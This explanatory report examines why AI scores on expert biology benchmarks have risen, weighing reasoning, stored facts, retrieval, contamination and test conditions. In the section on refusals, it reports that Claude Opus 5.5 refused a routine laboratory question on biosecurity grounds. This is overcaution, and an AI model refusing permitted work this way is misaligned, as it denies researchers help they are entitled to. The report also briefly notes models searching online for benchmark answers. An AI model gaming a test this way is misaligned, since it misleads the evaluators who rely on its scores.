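# Whether AI gains on expert-level biology questions come from better reasoning or better sources

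## What does it mean for an AI's biology answers to improve?

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text answers to questions. Evaluators compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks contain biology questions that would normally require a trained biologist, and scores on these have risen with each new release in a developer's series.

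The reason is less clear. One proposed explanation is better sources. Developers may now train models only on expert material, or let them search only expert material, which would keep out the errors of the wider internet. Other possible explanations are better reasoning, more facts stored in the model, leaked test questions, and changes in how evaluators run the tests. If better sources explain the gain, a laboratory could get much of it by connecting an older model to a good library. A gain from better reasoning should carry over to problems whose answers are not in any library, while a gain from leaked questions would mean that little had improved outside the test.

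### How a model comes by an answer

A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that computes how a text is likely to continue. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the text in a corpus (a collection of texts), and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever it predicts badly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that this stage takes weeks or months of computing over billions or trillions of examples and gives the model a broad base of information. The finished model has the weights but no copy of the corpus, and it tends to reproduce a fact that thousands of documents repeat more reliably than a fact that appeared once.

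Post-training then shapes how the model answers and reasons. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples from one field. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, a program can check the output automatically, which makes it easy to give many such rewards.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps take computing time whenever the model is used, and an evaluator can usually adjust how much reasoning the model does, a setting called reasoning effort. Bengio and colleagues compare answers with and without these steps, using a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A system that answered straight away offered a sugar cube. A system that wrote out its steps checked a pencil,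 coffee beans and a candle against each line and settled on the coffee bean. Sugar cubes and coffee are common knowledge, so the checking probably made the difference.

Retrieval helps a model without changing its weights. A search tool finds texts when the question is asked and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. A test is open-book if the model has search or supplied documents, and closed-book if it has neither.

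Retrieval can make a product better at answering biology questions without improving the model it is built on. Bengio and colleagues use the word "system" for one or more models combined with other components. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat interface and web access. In a test, the software around the model is called the harness, and it includes the prompts, tools, limits and scoring. If a company connected a better search tool and left the weights unchanged, its product could give better answers and score higher even though the model had become no better at biology.

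### Two expert questions

"Expert-level" biology questions can make very different demands. Suppose a grower crosses two AaBb plants. The letters stand for two genes, and each plant has one dominant version (allele) of each gene, written as a capital, and one recessive allele, written in lowercase. A plant's flowers are coloured only if it has at least one dominant allele of each gene. What ratio of coloured to white offspring should the grower expect?

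Nobody needs to have seen the answer to find it. Each parent passes on A or a with equal chance, so an offspring is aa with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and has at least one A with probability 3/4. The same holds for B. If the two genes sit on different chromosomes, the plant inherits them independently and the probabilities multiply:

P(coloured) = 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, and P(white) = 1 − 9/16 = 7/16.

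Strome, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying Mendelian vs non-Mendelian inheritance*, explain how a 9:7 ratio of purple to white flowers arises in peas. Purple flowers need the pigment anthocyanin, and two genes each serve a different step in making it, so a fault in either step leaves the flower white. The same reasoning applies to less familiar plants. *Mapping and validation of the epistatic D and P genes* reports that peel colour fit the same ratio in two second-generation eggplant populations, of 1,591 and 486 plants. A reader who had never thought about eggplants could have predicted this from the two-gene premise.

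Changing the premise slightly also shows whether a solver has followed the argument. If the two genes are so close together on one chromosome that they are almost always inherited together, the multiplication no longer holds. The ratio becomes about 3:1 if each parent carries both dominant alleles on the same copy of the chromosome, and about 1:1 if each parent carries them on different copies.

Now take a question about a binding constant: how tightly does a certain protein hold its target stretch of DNA, according to the one paper that measured it? Biochemists commonly express this as a dissociation constant,

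K_d = [protein][DNA] / [complex],

where the brackets stand for concentrations at equilibrium and a smaller value means tighter binding. To measure it, an experimenter can label the DNA with a radioactive tag, mix it with increasing amounts of protein and record how much complex forms. The equation defines the quantity without supplying its value. It holds for the protein streptavidin and the vitamin biotin, whose constant is around 10⁻¹⁴ molar, and it holds just as well for pairs that bind a billion times more weakly. An experienced biochemist might guess the order of magnitude from related proteins. The figure in the paper, which also depends on conditions such as temperature and salt, has to come from memory or from the paper.

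A question's subject label is a poor guide to whether answering it takes reasoning or information. The eggplant paper contains both a ratio that can be derived from a premise and a pigment reading, 7.43 mg per 100 g of fresh peel, that can only come from measurement. The wording of a question matters too. If the binding question stated that half the DNA was in complex when the free protein was at 20 nanomolar, the solver could work out that the constant is 20 nanomolar without a paper. Conversely, a student who has memorised "two complementary genes, nine to seven" can answer the flower question without reasoning.

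Many expert questions need both. To calculate what share of the DNA is in complex at 60 nanomolar of free protein, a solver must first obtain the constant and then compute 60 / (60 + 20) = 75%. A failure at either step gives a wrong answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that work on testing AI, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to identify the sub-components of what they measure and to measure them separately, or at least to keep them from confounding the result. A single biology benchmark score that covers flower questions, binding questions and mixtures of the two can rise for several unrelated reasons.

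### Five ways for a score to rise

The model may store more facts. Its developer may have pretrained a larger network, added papers to the corpus, or trained on the same papers more times. The newer model then gives the binding constant without looking it up, where the older one gave a plausible but wrong number. Storing more facts helps much less with the flower question, because the rules of inheritance are in every introductory textbook and the older model had almost certainly seen them.

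Better reasoning helps with the flower question. A weak solver may see two genes and answer 9:3:3:1, the textbook ratio for two genes that control two separate traits. A stronger one notices that both genes control the same trait, merges the last three classes and gets 9:7. It should also be able to handle genes that share a chromosome. On the binding question, better reasoning may keep the model from confusing micromolar with nanomolar or help it choose a sensible search term, but it will not produce the measurement.

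Retrieved text can supply the missing constant if the search tool finds the right paper and the model reads the right row of the right table. The table may list several variants of the protein at several salt concentrations, with a different constant for each combination. So an open-book gain on the binding question comes partly from better searching and reading, and it can occur without any new facts in the model's weights.

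A model may also have seen the questions before. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can raise the score on either example. On the flower question, the model can give the answer 9:7 by completing a familiar text, whether or not it could have derived it. On the binding question, a number learnt from the original paper looks identical to one learnt from a leaked test. However, training on the paper should also help with other questions about that protein, while a leaked item helps only with its own question. Contamination can also happen at search time, when the search tool returns pages derived from the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists searching online for benchmark answers among the ways models score highly without solving the task.

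Finally, the test conditions may have changed while the model's ability did not. Suppose a model gets the flower question right on 30% of attempts. If the evaluator now allows four independent attempts and counts the question as solved when any one of them is right, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A higher reasoning-effort setting can also raise the score, since it gives the model room to write out the fractions. On the binding question, a grader that accepts any value within a factor of two will pass answers that an exact match would fail. The International Network also warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning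 to emerge".

A single release may combine all five of these causes, but they leave different evidence. For example, a gain from retrieval should disappear when the evaluator switches off the search tool.

### Restricting sources and adding sources

The claim that models improved because they now use "only expert material" conflates two changes, adding sources and source restriction. Adding sources means putting new texts into the training corpus or into the collection a system searches. Source restriction means limiting either collection to chosen material, such as peer-reviewed papers. If a developer buys access to a publisher's journals and deletes a million web pages in the same month, no one can tell from the next benchmark score which change mattered.

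Restricting a collection adds no new information about any protein or plant, because everything in the restricted collection was already in the full one. It can help only by changing which documents get more weight in training or appear in search results. Training uses a limited amount of computing, so removing web pages allows more passes over the papers. A search tool returns a limited number of passages. If it returns five, and the paper with the binding constant ranks eighth behind seven popular web pages about the protein, the model doesn't see the paper. Removing those pages moves the paper to first place, and the model can then read the number. This works only if the paper was already in the collection.

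Another reason to restrict the sources a model sees is that irrelevant ones may distract it. Bengio and colleagues note that accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when the problem description includes irrelevant information, and an irrelevant web page could plausibly do similar damage to a model's answer to a biology question.

The best argument for restricting sources is probably that the selection itself carries information, because a curator who keeps a text is judging it reliable. That seems right, but the judgement only changes how much weight each existing text gets, and a developer could convey the same judgement by labelling or ranking sources without removing any.

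Removing sources can also make answers worse. The constant may appear only in a doctoral thesis or a database, which a rule of "peer-reviewed papers only" would exclude. Answers to the flower question could get worse too, since the clearest step-by-step explanations of such crosses may be in lecture notes and student forums, while a research paper may give only the ratio.

### Why sources, reasoning and memory all look plausible

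Someone who credits curated sources has a real problem in mind. Strome and colleagues surveyed 461 undergraduates after hearing that students were confused about which traits count as Mendelian, meaning that their alleles pass from parent to offspring according to Mendel's laws. Traits governed by several genes do count, since an odd ratio such as 9:7 reflects what the gene products do in the plant and not how the alleles pass on. Depending on the example, only 25–52% of the students classified such less simple cases correctly, and some of those who went wrong cited Khan Academy and Wikipedia, both of which listed multigene traits as non-Mendelian. A model trained on the same pages has met the same mistake. If a benchmark asks whether the flower colour shows Mendelian inheritance, a cleaner corpus might well produce the better answer, although the arithmetic behind 9:7 would be no different.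 (Strome and colleagues themselves want experts to help correct the pages, which would improve the sources without removing any.)

The case for reasoning starts with how developers have recently improved AI systems. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and systems that write out their steps have made significant progress on structured scientific questions. These findings cover AI in general. Reasoning may help less in biology than in mathematics, because so many biology answers have to be looked up, like the binding constant, rather than worked out, like the flower ratio.

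Biology is full of names, measurements and exceptions that can't be derived from principles, so a model that stores more of them in its weights should score higher even if its reasoning hasn't improved. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the earlier improvement in AI models to larger models, more data and more computing during initial training, which is when a model learns most of its facts.

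Outsiders cannot determine whether the gains come from better reasoning or better sources by looking up each model's training data. Some developers are open about their methods, but Bengio and colleagues describe disclosure about training data as limited and inconsistent, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. For most leading models, people outside the company therefore cannot use the public record to confirm or rule out a claim that the developer trained only on expert biology, so the evidence has to come from how the models perform.

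## How far have scores risen, and were the tests comparable?

In November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 39% of the questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark. Two years later, the company's GPT-5.2 correctly answered 92%. But GPQA contains very little biology, and results on benchmarks with more biology have been less consistent.

### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA's questions to be hard to answer by looking things up. People who held or were working towards PhDs in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions with four options each. Other specialists in the same field got about 65% right. Skilled non-experts, typically with PhDs in other fields, could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but got only 34%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence against the idea that access to sources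 is enough, since the non-experts had the open web rather than a curated expert library.

Developers usually report scores on a subset called Diamond, 198 questions chosen because the specialist checkers answered them correctly and most non-experts did not. Because of this selection, the original checkers' scores on Diamond overstate how accurate experts are. OpenAI later recruited a separate group of PhD holders, who scored about 70%.

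Only 19 of the 198 Diamond questions are biology. GPT-5.2 scored 92%, so it missed about 16 questions. Its biology score could be anywhere from 16% (3 of 19), if all 16 were biology questions, to 100%, if none were, though neither extreme is likely. Going from no biology questions right to all 19 would add less than 10 points to a model's Diamond score, so most of the 53-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 must have come from physics and chemistry.

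### Tests closer to laboratory biology

*LAB-Bench* provides better evidence. FutureHouse, a research organisation that wants to automate science, introduced it in 2024 with 2,457 questions in eight categories. The questions were meant to test research tasks rather than textbook knowledge. A model might have to find a result in a paper, read a figure, look up a database entry, work out why a laboratory protocol failed or plan how to insert one piece of DNA into another.

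By 2026, models scored so close to the maximum on parts of this benchmark that the questions could barely separate them. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports near-maximum or better-than-human results in several categories, based partly on developers' own publications. Scores on the DNA-cloning questions, which were very hard in 2024, have passed the human level, although the paper repeats an earlier warning about how well the human comparison was done. Database questions remain difficult. Two figures with the same label may also come from different tests, because OpenAI wrote its own open-answer version of the protocol questions.

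The Virology Capabilities Test contains difficult questions about practical virology, some with images. Each question lists several statements, and the solver must select all and only the true ones, so blind guessing scores much lower than on GPQA. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and roughly three points less for GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is 21.6%. OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent evaluator, access to the model before release. OpenAI suggested ways to improve the model's performance, but SecureBio controlled the method.

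Also in November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI and Ligo, a biotechnology company that designs enzymes, drew the tasks from real experiments. The model gets gel images, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope pictures and instrument readings. OpenAI argues that benchmarks made from published figures may miss the ambiguity of everyday data, which seems right, because scientists choose their clearest image for a paper. OpenAI reports that scores improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but it built both models and the test, so its result deserves less weight than SecureBio's.

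OpenAI has published a more detailed comparison of the same two models in a neighbouring field, medicinal chemistry. Its *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems. At the same reasoning-effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%. IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力* that the models had no tools and that OpenAI could not rule out earlier exposure to the published papers behind the problems.

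GPT-6 Astra's average score combines uneven results across tasks. IT之家 reports that the model earned 95.4% of the credit for assembling molecular structures, but only about half of the credit for choosing compounds and for predicting their numerical properties. In one problem, the model had to join a core and two side groups while preserving a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra got it right in all ten attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol built a ring of 15 atoms and got it wrong in all ten. Errors like this can make later answers wrong too, because a model that has misread the molecule is predicting the properties of a different compound. Part of the 25-point gain may therefore come from handling structures more accurately, with little change in what the model knows about drugs.

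Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, describe 20 tasks that their company, Gamow Labs, built from real laboratory records. The test is unrelated to FutureHouse's similarly named benchmark. Each task gives the model the evidence that a laboratory had at some decision point and requires it to choose the next experiment. Graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria taken from what the laboratory decided. The best two models met about 40% of the criteria. The source records are unlikely to be on the internet, so the test is a useful check on the high scores elsewhere, but without scores for older models it can't show a trend.

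The table lists the scores for which the model, setting and evaluator are clear. An asterisk marks an overall score rather than a biology score.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Human baseline | Tools | Answer format | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, 2023 | GPT-4 | 39%* | About 65% (experts, full set) | Off | Four options | The benchmark's makers |
| GPQA Diamond, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92%* | About 70% (experts) | Off | Four options | OpenAI |
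| Virology Capabilities Test, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 58% | 21.6% (experts) | None mentioned | Select every true statement | SecureBio |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | 21.6% (experts) | None mentioned | Select every true statement | SecureBio |
| MedChemBench, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2%* | None given | Off | Open, with partial credit | OpenAI |
| MedChemBench, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 83.3%* | None given | Off | Open, with partial credit | OpenAI |
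| MedChemBench, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 84.5%* | None given | Off | Open, with partial credit | OpenAI |
| LabBench (Gamow Labs), 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | None given | Vendor's own harness | Open, graded on 20–22 criteria | Gamow Labs |
| LabBench (Gamow Labs), 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | None given | Vendor's own harness | Open, graded on 20–22 criteria | Gamow Labs |

Rows can be compared only within the same benchmark, and sometimes not even then. In the Gamow Labs test, each model ran once per task in its developer's harness. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35, so their tied scores may not reflect equal effort. Reasoning effort also affects scores, and OpenAI runs its capability tests at the maximum setting to get an upper bound that many users will never see. Benchmark versions also differ. OpenAI reports 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on GeneBench-Pro,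 a data-analysis benchmark, and below 5% for GPT-5 on the original GeneBench, but the difference reflects both a better model and a different set of problems.

### What multiple choice adds to a score

Options help a solver who doesn't know the answer. In the simplest case, a solver knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest:

score = p + (1 − p)/4, so p = (score − 0.25)/0.75.

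If a model guesses at random among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, GPT-4's 39% on GPQA corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers, and GPT-5.2's 92% to knowing about 89%. The corrected gain is about 70 points, larger than the raw gain of 53, because GPT-4 had more questions to guess on and so guessing added more to its score.

Partial knowledge lets solvers do better than blind guessing on multiple-choice questions. On the question about how tightly a protein holds its DNA, a biochemist who has never seen the paper may still expect a value in the nanomolar range. If the options are 20 picomolar, 20 nanomolar, 20 micromolar and 20 millimolar, that expectation is enough for full marks. Without the options, the same biochemist would probably get the number wrong.

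Laurent and colleagues removed this help when they built LABBench2, a successor to LAB-Bench with more than 1,900 tasks. They also made the tasks more realistic. LAB-Bench questions about figures included the figure, but in LABBench2 the model must by default find the paper first. DNA sequences, which were part of the question in LAB-Bench, can now be supplied as files or left for the model to fetch. Every model scored lower on LABBench2, by 26 to 46 points, in every family of tasks that the two benchmarks share.

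Models scored 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench because LABBench2 is harder, so comparing scores across the two could make it look as if models had become worse at biology. For example, if an older model scores 80% on LAB-Bench and a newer one scores 60% on LABBench2, adding back the 26 to 46 points gives the newer model anything from 86% to an impossible 106%. No fixed adjustment converts scores from one benchmark to the other, so an evaluator who wants to compare the two models has to run both on the same one.

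We also can't attribute the whole drop to open answers. With four options, removing the chance to guess blindly lowers a score by at most 25 points, and by that much only for a solver who knows nothing. Laurent and colleagues attribute the gap to open answers and realistic tasks together. They also wrote most of the literature questions and all of the figure and table questions from scratch, so some of the drop may come from harder questions. Nobody can separate these causes from the totals alone.

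A comparison within LABBench2 comes closer to isolating one condition. For each of 101 figures and 100 tables, Laurent and colleagues made three versions of the task. The model received an image of the figure or table, the full paper containing it, or neither, in which case it had to find the paper itself. All three versions require an open answer. Accuracy was highest with the image, lower with the full paper, and lowest when the model had to search. Models had become good at reading a figure they were given, but had trouble finding the right one. Web search and code tools raised scores on several task families but did not remove this difficulty.

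GPT-5.2 Pro scored poorly on the DNA tasks that supplied sequences as files because OpenAI's programming interface didn't accept the right file types. A reader who saw only the score could conclude that the model was bad at molecular biology. On the cloning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with files than with sequences pasted into the question, at least when they had tools. Laurent and colleagues suspect this is because the sequences are long, often 3,000 DNA letters or more. The comparison is shaky because there were only 14 cloning tasks, so each is worth about 7 points.

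### When a model refuses

A model can also score zero on a question it could have answered. In September 2026, the researcher Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick compared several models on a single question (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). They asked how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells in a clinical sample so that an enzyme can remove the human DNA before sequencing, and why this method works best in a very salty solution. Laboratories use the method to make microbial DNA easier to detect.

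Claude Opus 5 wrote a report that Quick graded at 75%, while its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused on biosecurity grounds. Both ran at high reasoning effort in the same harness, with tools for searching and reading papers. A benchmark that counted the refusal as a wrong answer would show a drop from 75% to 0%.

This was one question with one judge, so it doesn't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses or whether it knows more biology than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did worse here because it refused to answer, not because it couldn't work out the answer. There is also evidence that it has plenty of ability in the area. SecureBio's chart of Virology Capabilities Test scores, which leaves out refused questions, places it level with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top.

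Every model that responded had access to search, and Quick found their factual accuracy uniformly high, but they differed in how well they judged conflicting evidence. Several repeated a claim that the method cannot detect RNA viruses, citing a study that had never tested for them. Better search would not have fixed that mistake, since the models had already found the study.

Evaluators can count refusals as wrong answers or exclude them from the score. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20 scores 60% (60/100) if refusals count as wrong and 75% (60/80) if they are excluded. The lower score is closer to what a user gets, while the higher score is closer to what the model can do. Excluding refusals may, however, overstate the ability of a model that tends to refuse the hardest questions.

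SecureBio excludes refusals, and its 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from a variant with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. Researchers using the public product may get less help than that figure suggests. Excluding refusals is the better choice for studying why models have improved, because a company can change its filters without changing the model's knowledge or reasoning.

### When the answer key is wrong

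Expert questions are hard to write and hard to check, so some of the official answers are wrong. In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) had 22 research groups write a bioengineering benchmark that included 380 multiple-choice questions. Experts reviewed the questions before the team tested any models. After testing, the team gave the 40 questions with the highest and lowest model accuracy to specialists from other groups, who didn't know whether models had scored high or low on each one. The specialists flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal.

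Ye and colleagues deliberately picked the most suspicious questions, so their results don't imply that half the benchmark was faulty. Still, at least 21 of the 380 questions, or 5.5%, needed attention after passing expert review. Some of these may have had ambiguous wording rather than a wrong answer. The problem isn't confined to new benchmarks. In 2025 FutureHouse disputed a substantial share of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad expert-written benchmark, and its makers had questions in those subjects reviewed again.

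The effect on a score is easy to write down. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as a faulty key. Then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m.

A model that always gives the true answer has a = 1 and m = 0, so it scores 1 − e. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, that model scores 90%.

Errors in a test's answer key can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of the questions. An older model that answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and gives the key's wrong answer on 80% of the faulty ones scores 81% + 8% = 89%. A newer model that answers 98% of the sound questions correctly and never gives the key's wrong answer scores 88.2%, so it ranks lower despite being more accurate on the sound questions.

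An older model could plausibly share the answer key's mistakes if they are common ones, such as Wikipedia's mislabelling of multigene traits as non-Mendelian. If a question writer had picked up that error, a model that learned it from the web would be marked right, and a model trained on more accurate material would be marked wrong. A benchmark with enough such questions would hide the benefit that people expect from expert sources.

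A few wrong answer keys can't explain a rise from 20% to 60%, but they can distort comparisons between scores near the top. GPT-5.2 missed about 16 questions on GPQA Diamond. If six of those had wrong keys (an invented number), only about ten were real errors. A later model could then gain 2.5 points either by fixing five of those errors or by learning to match five of the wrong keys.

Correcting a benchmark also changes models' scores. A model that answers 323 of 380 questions correctly scores 85%. If an audit removes 21 questions that the model got wrong, its score rises to 90% (323 of 359). Ye and colleagues audited questions from both ends of the range, so the ones they removed may not all have been questions a model got wrong, and they recomputed every multiple-choice result on the remaining 359 questions. But comparing an old model's score from before an audit with a new model's score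 from after it can overstate the improvement.

### Which gains hold up

Quirks of format or marking can't explain the rise in GPQA scores from 39% to 92%. Both scores come from four-option questions, correcting for guessing makes the gain larger, and a few errors in the answer key couldn't produce a gain of this size. But very few of the questions are about biology, and the questions have been public since 2023, so models may have been trained on them.

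Of the biology results, the virology result is the most secure. SecureBio, an organization outside the company, ran the test, treated refusals the same way for each model, and found that scores rose across models released from late 2023 to late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on an updated version of the test that leaves less room for shortcuts. If shortcuts had accounted for much of its original score, its score on the updated version should have been lower. The model leads the expert baseline by about 39 points, which is more than a few faulty answer keys could explain.

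The latest release brought much smaller gains. GPT-6.2 Astra gained about three points on the virology test and improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but it scored lower on SecureBio's molecular biology test and on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. Similarly, MedChemBench scores rose 25 points from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, then only 1.2 points to GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had trained GPT-6.2 Astra on more expert facts, it would presumably have hoped for a better result on World-Class Biology in particular, but one small decline is weak evidence about how the model was trained.

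Near-saturated scores in some LAB-Bench categories show only that models have become much better at questions that come with answer options and the relevant material. Scores are 26 to 46 points lower on LABBench2, so this skill does not yet extend to finding the material and answering unaided.

The jump on MedChemBench is the most useful for separating the possible causes, even though the subject is medicinal chemistry and the developer ran the test. Both models answered the same problems at the same reasoning setting and without tools, including search, so the gain must come from the models themselves rather than from a better search collection. Leaked papers could account for some of it, and a training corpus with more expert chemistry might also have helped.

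## Does training only on expert sources make a model better at biology?

A model that answers without looking anything up can recall only what was in its training text, so that text needs to include expert material. But experiments give little support for excluding everything else. In one, training on well-filtered web text worked better than training on curated medical collections. In another, a model given extra training on raw research articles did slightly worse than one without it.

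### What a restricted corpus gains and loses

Developers pay for each token (a word or part of a word) a model trains on. Suppose a developer can afford to train on D tokens and has E tokens of expert text and W tokens of other text. If the model trains evenly on all the text, it makes D/(E + W) passes over the expert text. If it trains only on the expert text, it makes D/E passes.

Suppose a model trains on 500 billion tokens, drawn either from a mixed corpus of 50 billion tokens of papers and 950 billion tokens of web pages, or from the papers alone (these figures are invented). Training covers only half of the mixed corpus, so the one paper that reports our protein's binding constant has an even chance of being included. If the model trains on the papers alone, it goes through them ten times, and the constant appears ten times.

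But the developer can repeat the papers without excluding web pages. Spending 40% of the budget on papers allows four passes over them and leaves 300 billion tokens for web pages. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as useful as new text, and that further passes eventually add nothing. The developer can therefore get most of the benefit of repetition without training only on papers.

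Training only on expert sources excludes the errors in other text, such as web pages that list multigene traits as non-Mendelian. Papers also contain errors, including findings that later work overturned, but they are less likely to contain errors about introductory genetics.

Training only on expert sources also removes explanations, which research papers often leave out. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedLLM* that the abstract-style prose in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, underrepresents explanations and the way people ask medical questions. So they searched ordinary web text for passages that resembled medical test questions, and trained a very small model on those, with 0.1 billion parameters (weights).

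After training on each benchmark's practice questions, this model came within 2.9 points of a medically adapted model 70 times its size on questions that included the relevant passage. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions that it had to answer from memory, it scored close to chance, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to its size. The comparison models came from other teams and differ in many ways, so the results can't show that web text was the better choice. The description of the corpus also can't be right, because Rahman and colleagues report drawing three barely overlapping sets of a million passages each from a pool of two million.

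Training only on expert sources probably also gives a model less practice in reasoning. The flower question requires fractions and step-by-step argument, which a model can learn from text unrelated to biology, such as mathematics lessons, computer code and forum posts in which someone works through a problem.

### Models trained on scientific text

Some developers have trained models only on expert sources. Meta trained Galactica, released in November 2022, on 106 billion tokens of papers, reference material and scientific databases. The largest version, with 120 billion parameters, scored 52.9% on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and 77.6% on PubMedQA, which uses yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts. Both scores were records at the time. Galactica also beat two larger general models, OPT-175B and BLOOM, on a broad collection of general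 tasks, which is about the best result for expert-only training. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days, when users showed that Galactica produced fluent but false scientific text despite its training on papers.

Researchers at Stanford restricted the sources further with BioMedLM, a model with 2.7 billion parameters trained only on PubMed abstracts and articles. It scored 57.3% on MedMCQA and 69.0% on a medical genetics exam. It slightly outscored Galactica on MedMCQA at less than a fortieth of the size, but its developers had first fine-tuned it, or trained it further on examples of the task. Neither project's headline scores include a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on mixed text, so we can't determine from them what the restriction contributed.

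By 2023 general models had overtaken the specialised ones. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 adapted to medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then got 90.2% from GPT-4 without training it further on medicine. They used a prompting method called Medprompt, which shows the model similar questions with worked answers, has it write out its reasoning, and takes a vote over several attempts with the answer options shuffled. GPT-4 scored about 82% with a plain prompt, so Medprompt added about 8 points, roughly twice the gap between the two systems. However, the systems used different base models, and PaLM 2 might have done worse without its medical training.

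In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. When the models saw three solved examples before each question, the medical version was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The rest were ties. One of the medical models was Meditron, a general model trained further on 48.1 billion tokens of PubMed articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines. Training on that much expert text should have improved its answers to medical exam questions if such text reliably helps.

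These medical models were all built from general-purpose models, so none had learned from expert text alone. Jeong and colleagues tested whether adding a stage of medical training helps, and in most of their comparisons it did not.

### Experiments that change only the corpus

*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) comes closest to testing source restriction. Its experiments keep the training configuration fixed and vary only the corpus. Well-filtered web text beat curated medical corpora. The models were French medical encoders, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as sorting and labelling documents. They don't write answers, so the result applies to biology questions only by analogy.

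The form of expert text can matter even when its source stays the same. *Beyond Captions* (2026) compared a model trained on raw biomedical articles with one trained on reconstructed versions containing the same number of tokens. Both models read images as well as text, and both then received the same short course of fine-tuning. In one comparison, the model trained on reconstructed articles scored 2.35 points higher on medical tests than the one trained on raw articles, but only 0.99 points higher than a model that received just the fine-tuning. By subtraction, the model trained on raw articles scored 1.36 points lower than the model trained on no articles. On general and scientific tests, the same subtraction gives a loss of 2.43 points. These differences are small, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that expert text helps simply because experts wrote it.

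Filtering expert literature has produced small and uneven gains. In *Biomed-Enriched* (2025), selecting and reweighting biomedical text raised the average score across several medical benchmarks from 60.41% to 61.08%. Keeping the more educational passages added two points in medical genetics, or two questions on a 100-question test. On college biology, the most relevant test here, the model trained on unfiltered text scored higher than any model trained on filtered text.

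The largest gain came from adding material. In *TheBioCollection*, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026) turned databases of molecules, proteins, genes and cells into 52.6 billion tokens of readable text. A single record might include a protein's function, the compounds that bind it and how tightly they bind. The team also ran standard software on the records and wrote out the properties it computed. Training a general 16-billion-parameter model on this text and research papers more than doubled its score on the team's biology tests, with little loss of general language ability. The model also beat a version further trained only on web text.

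Seo and colleagues built the test to match the corpus, though. One type of task asks the model to mark a feature such as a splice site in a stretch of DNA, and the corpus contains many exercises of the same kind. The team kept the test's molecules and sequences out of training, so the model wasn't repeating answers, but it had practised the format. The gain might be much smaller on questions that someone else wrote. The training mixture still included some web text, which Seo and colleagues credit with preserving general ability.

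### Taking a topic out of the training text

The clearest evidence of what training text contributes comes from an experiment that removed expert text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to build models without knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied the training text.

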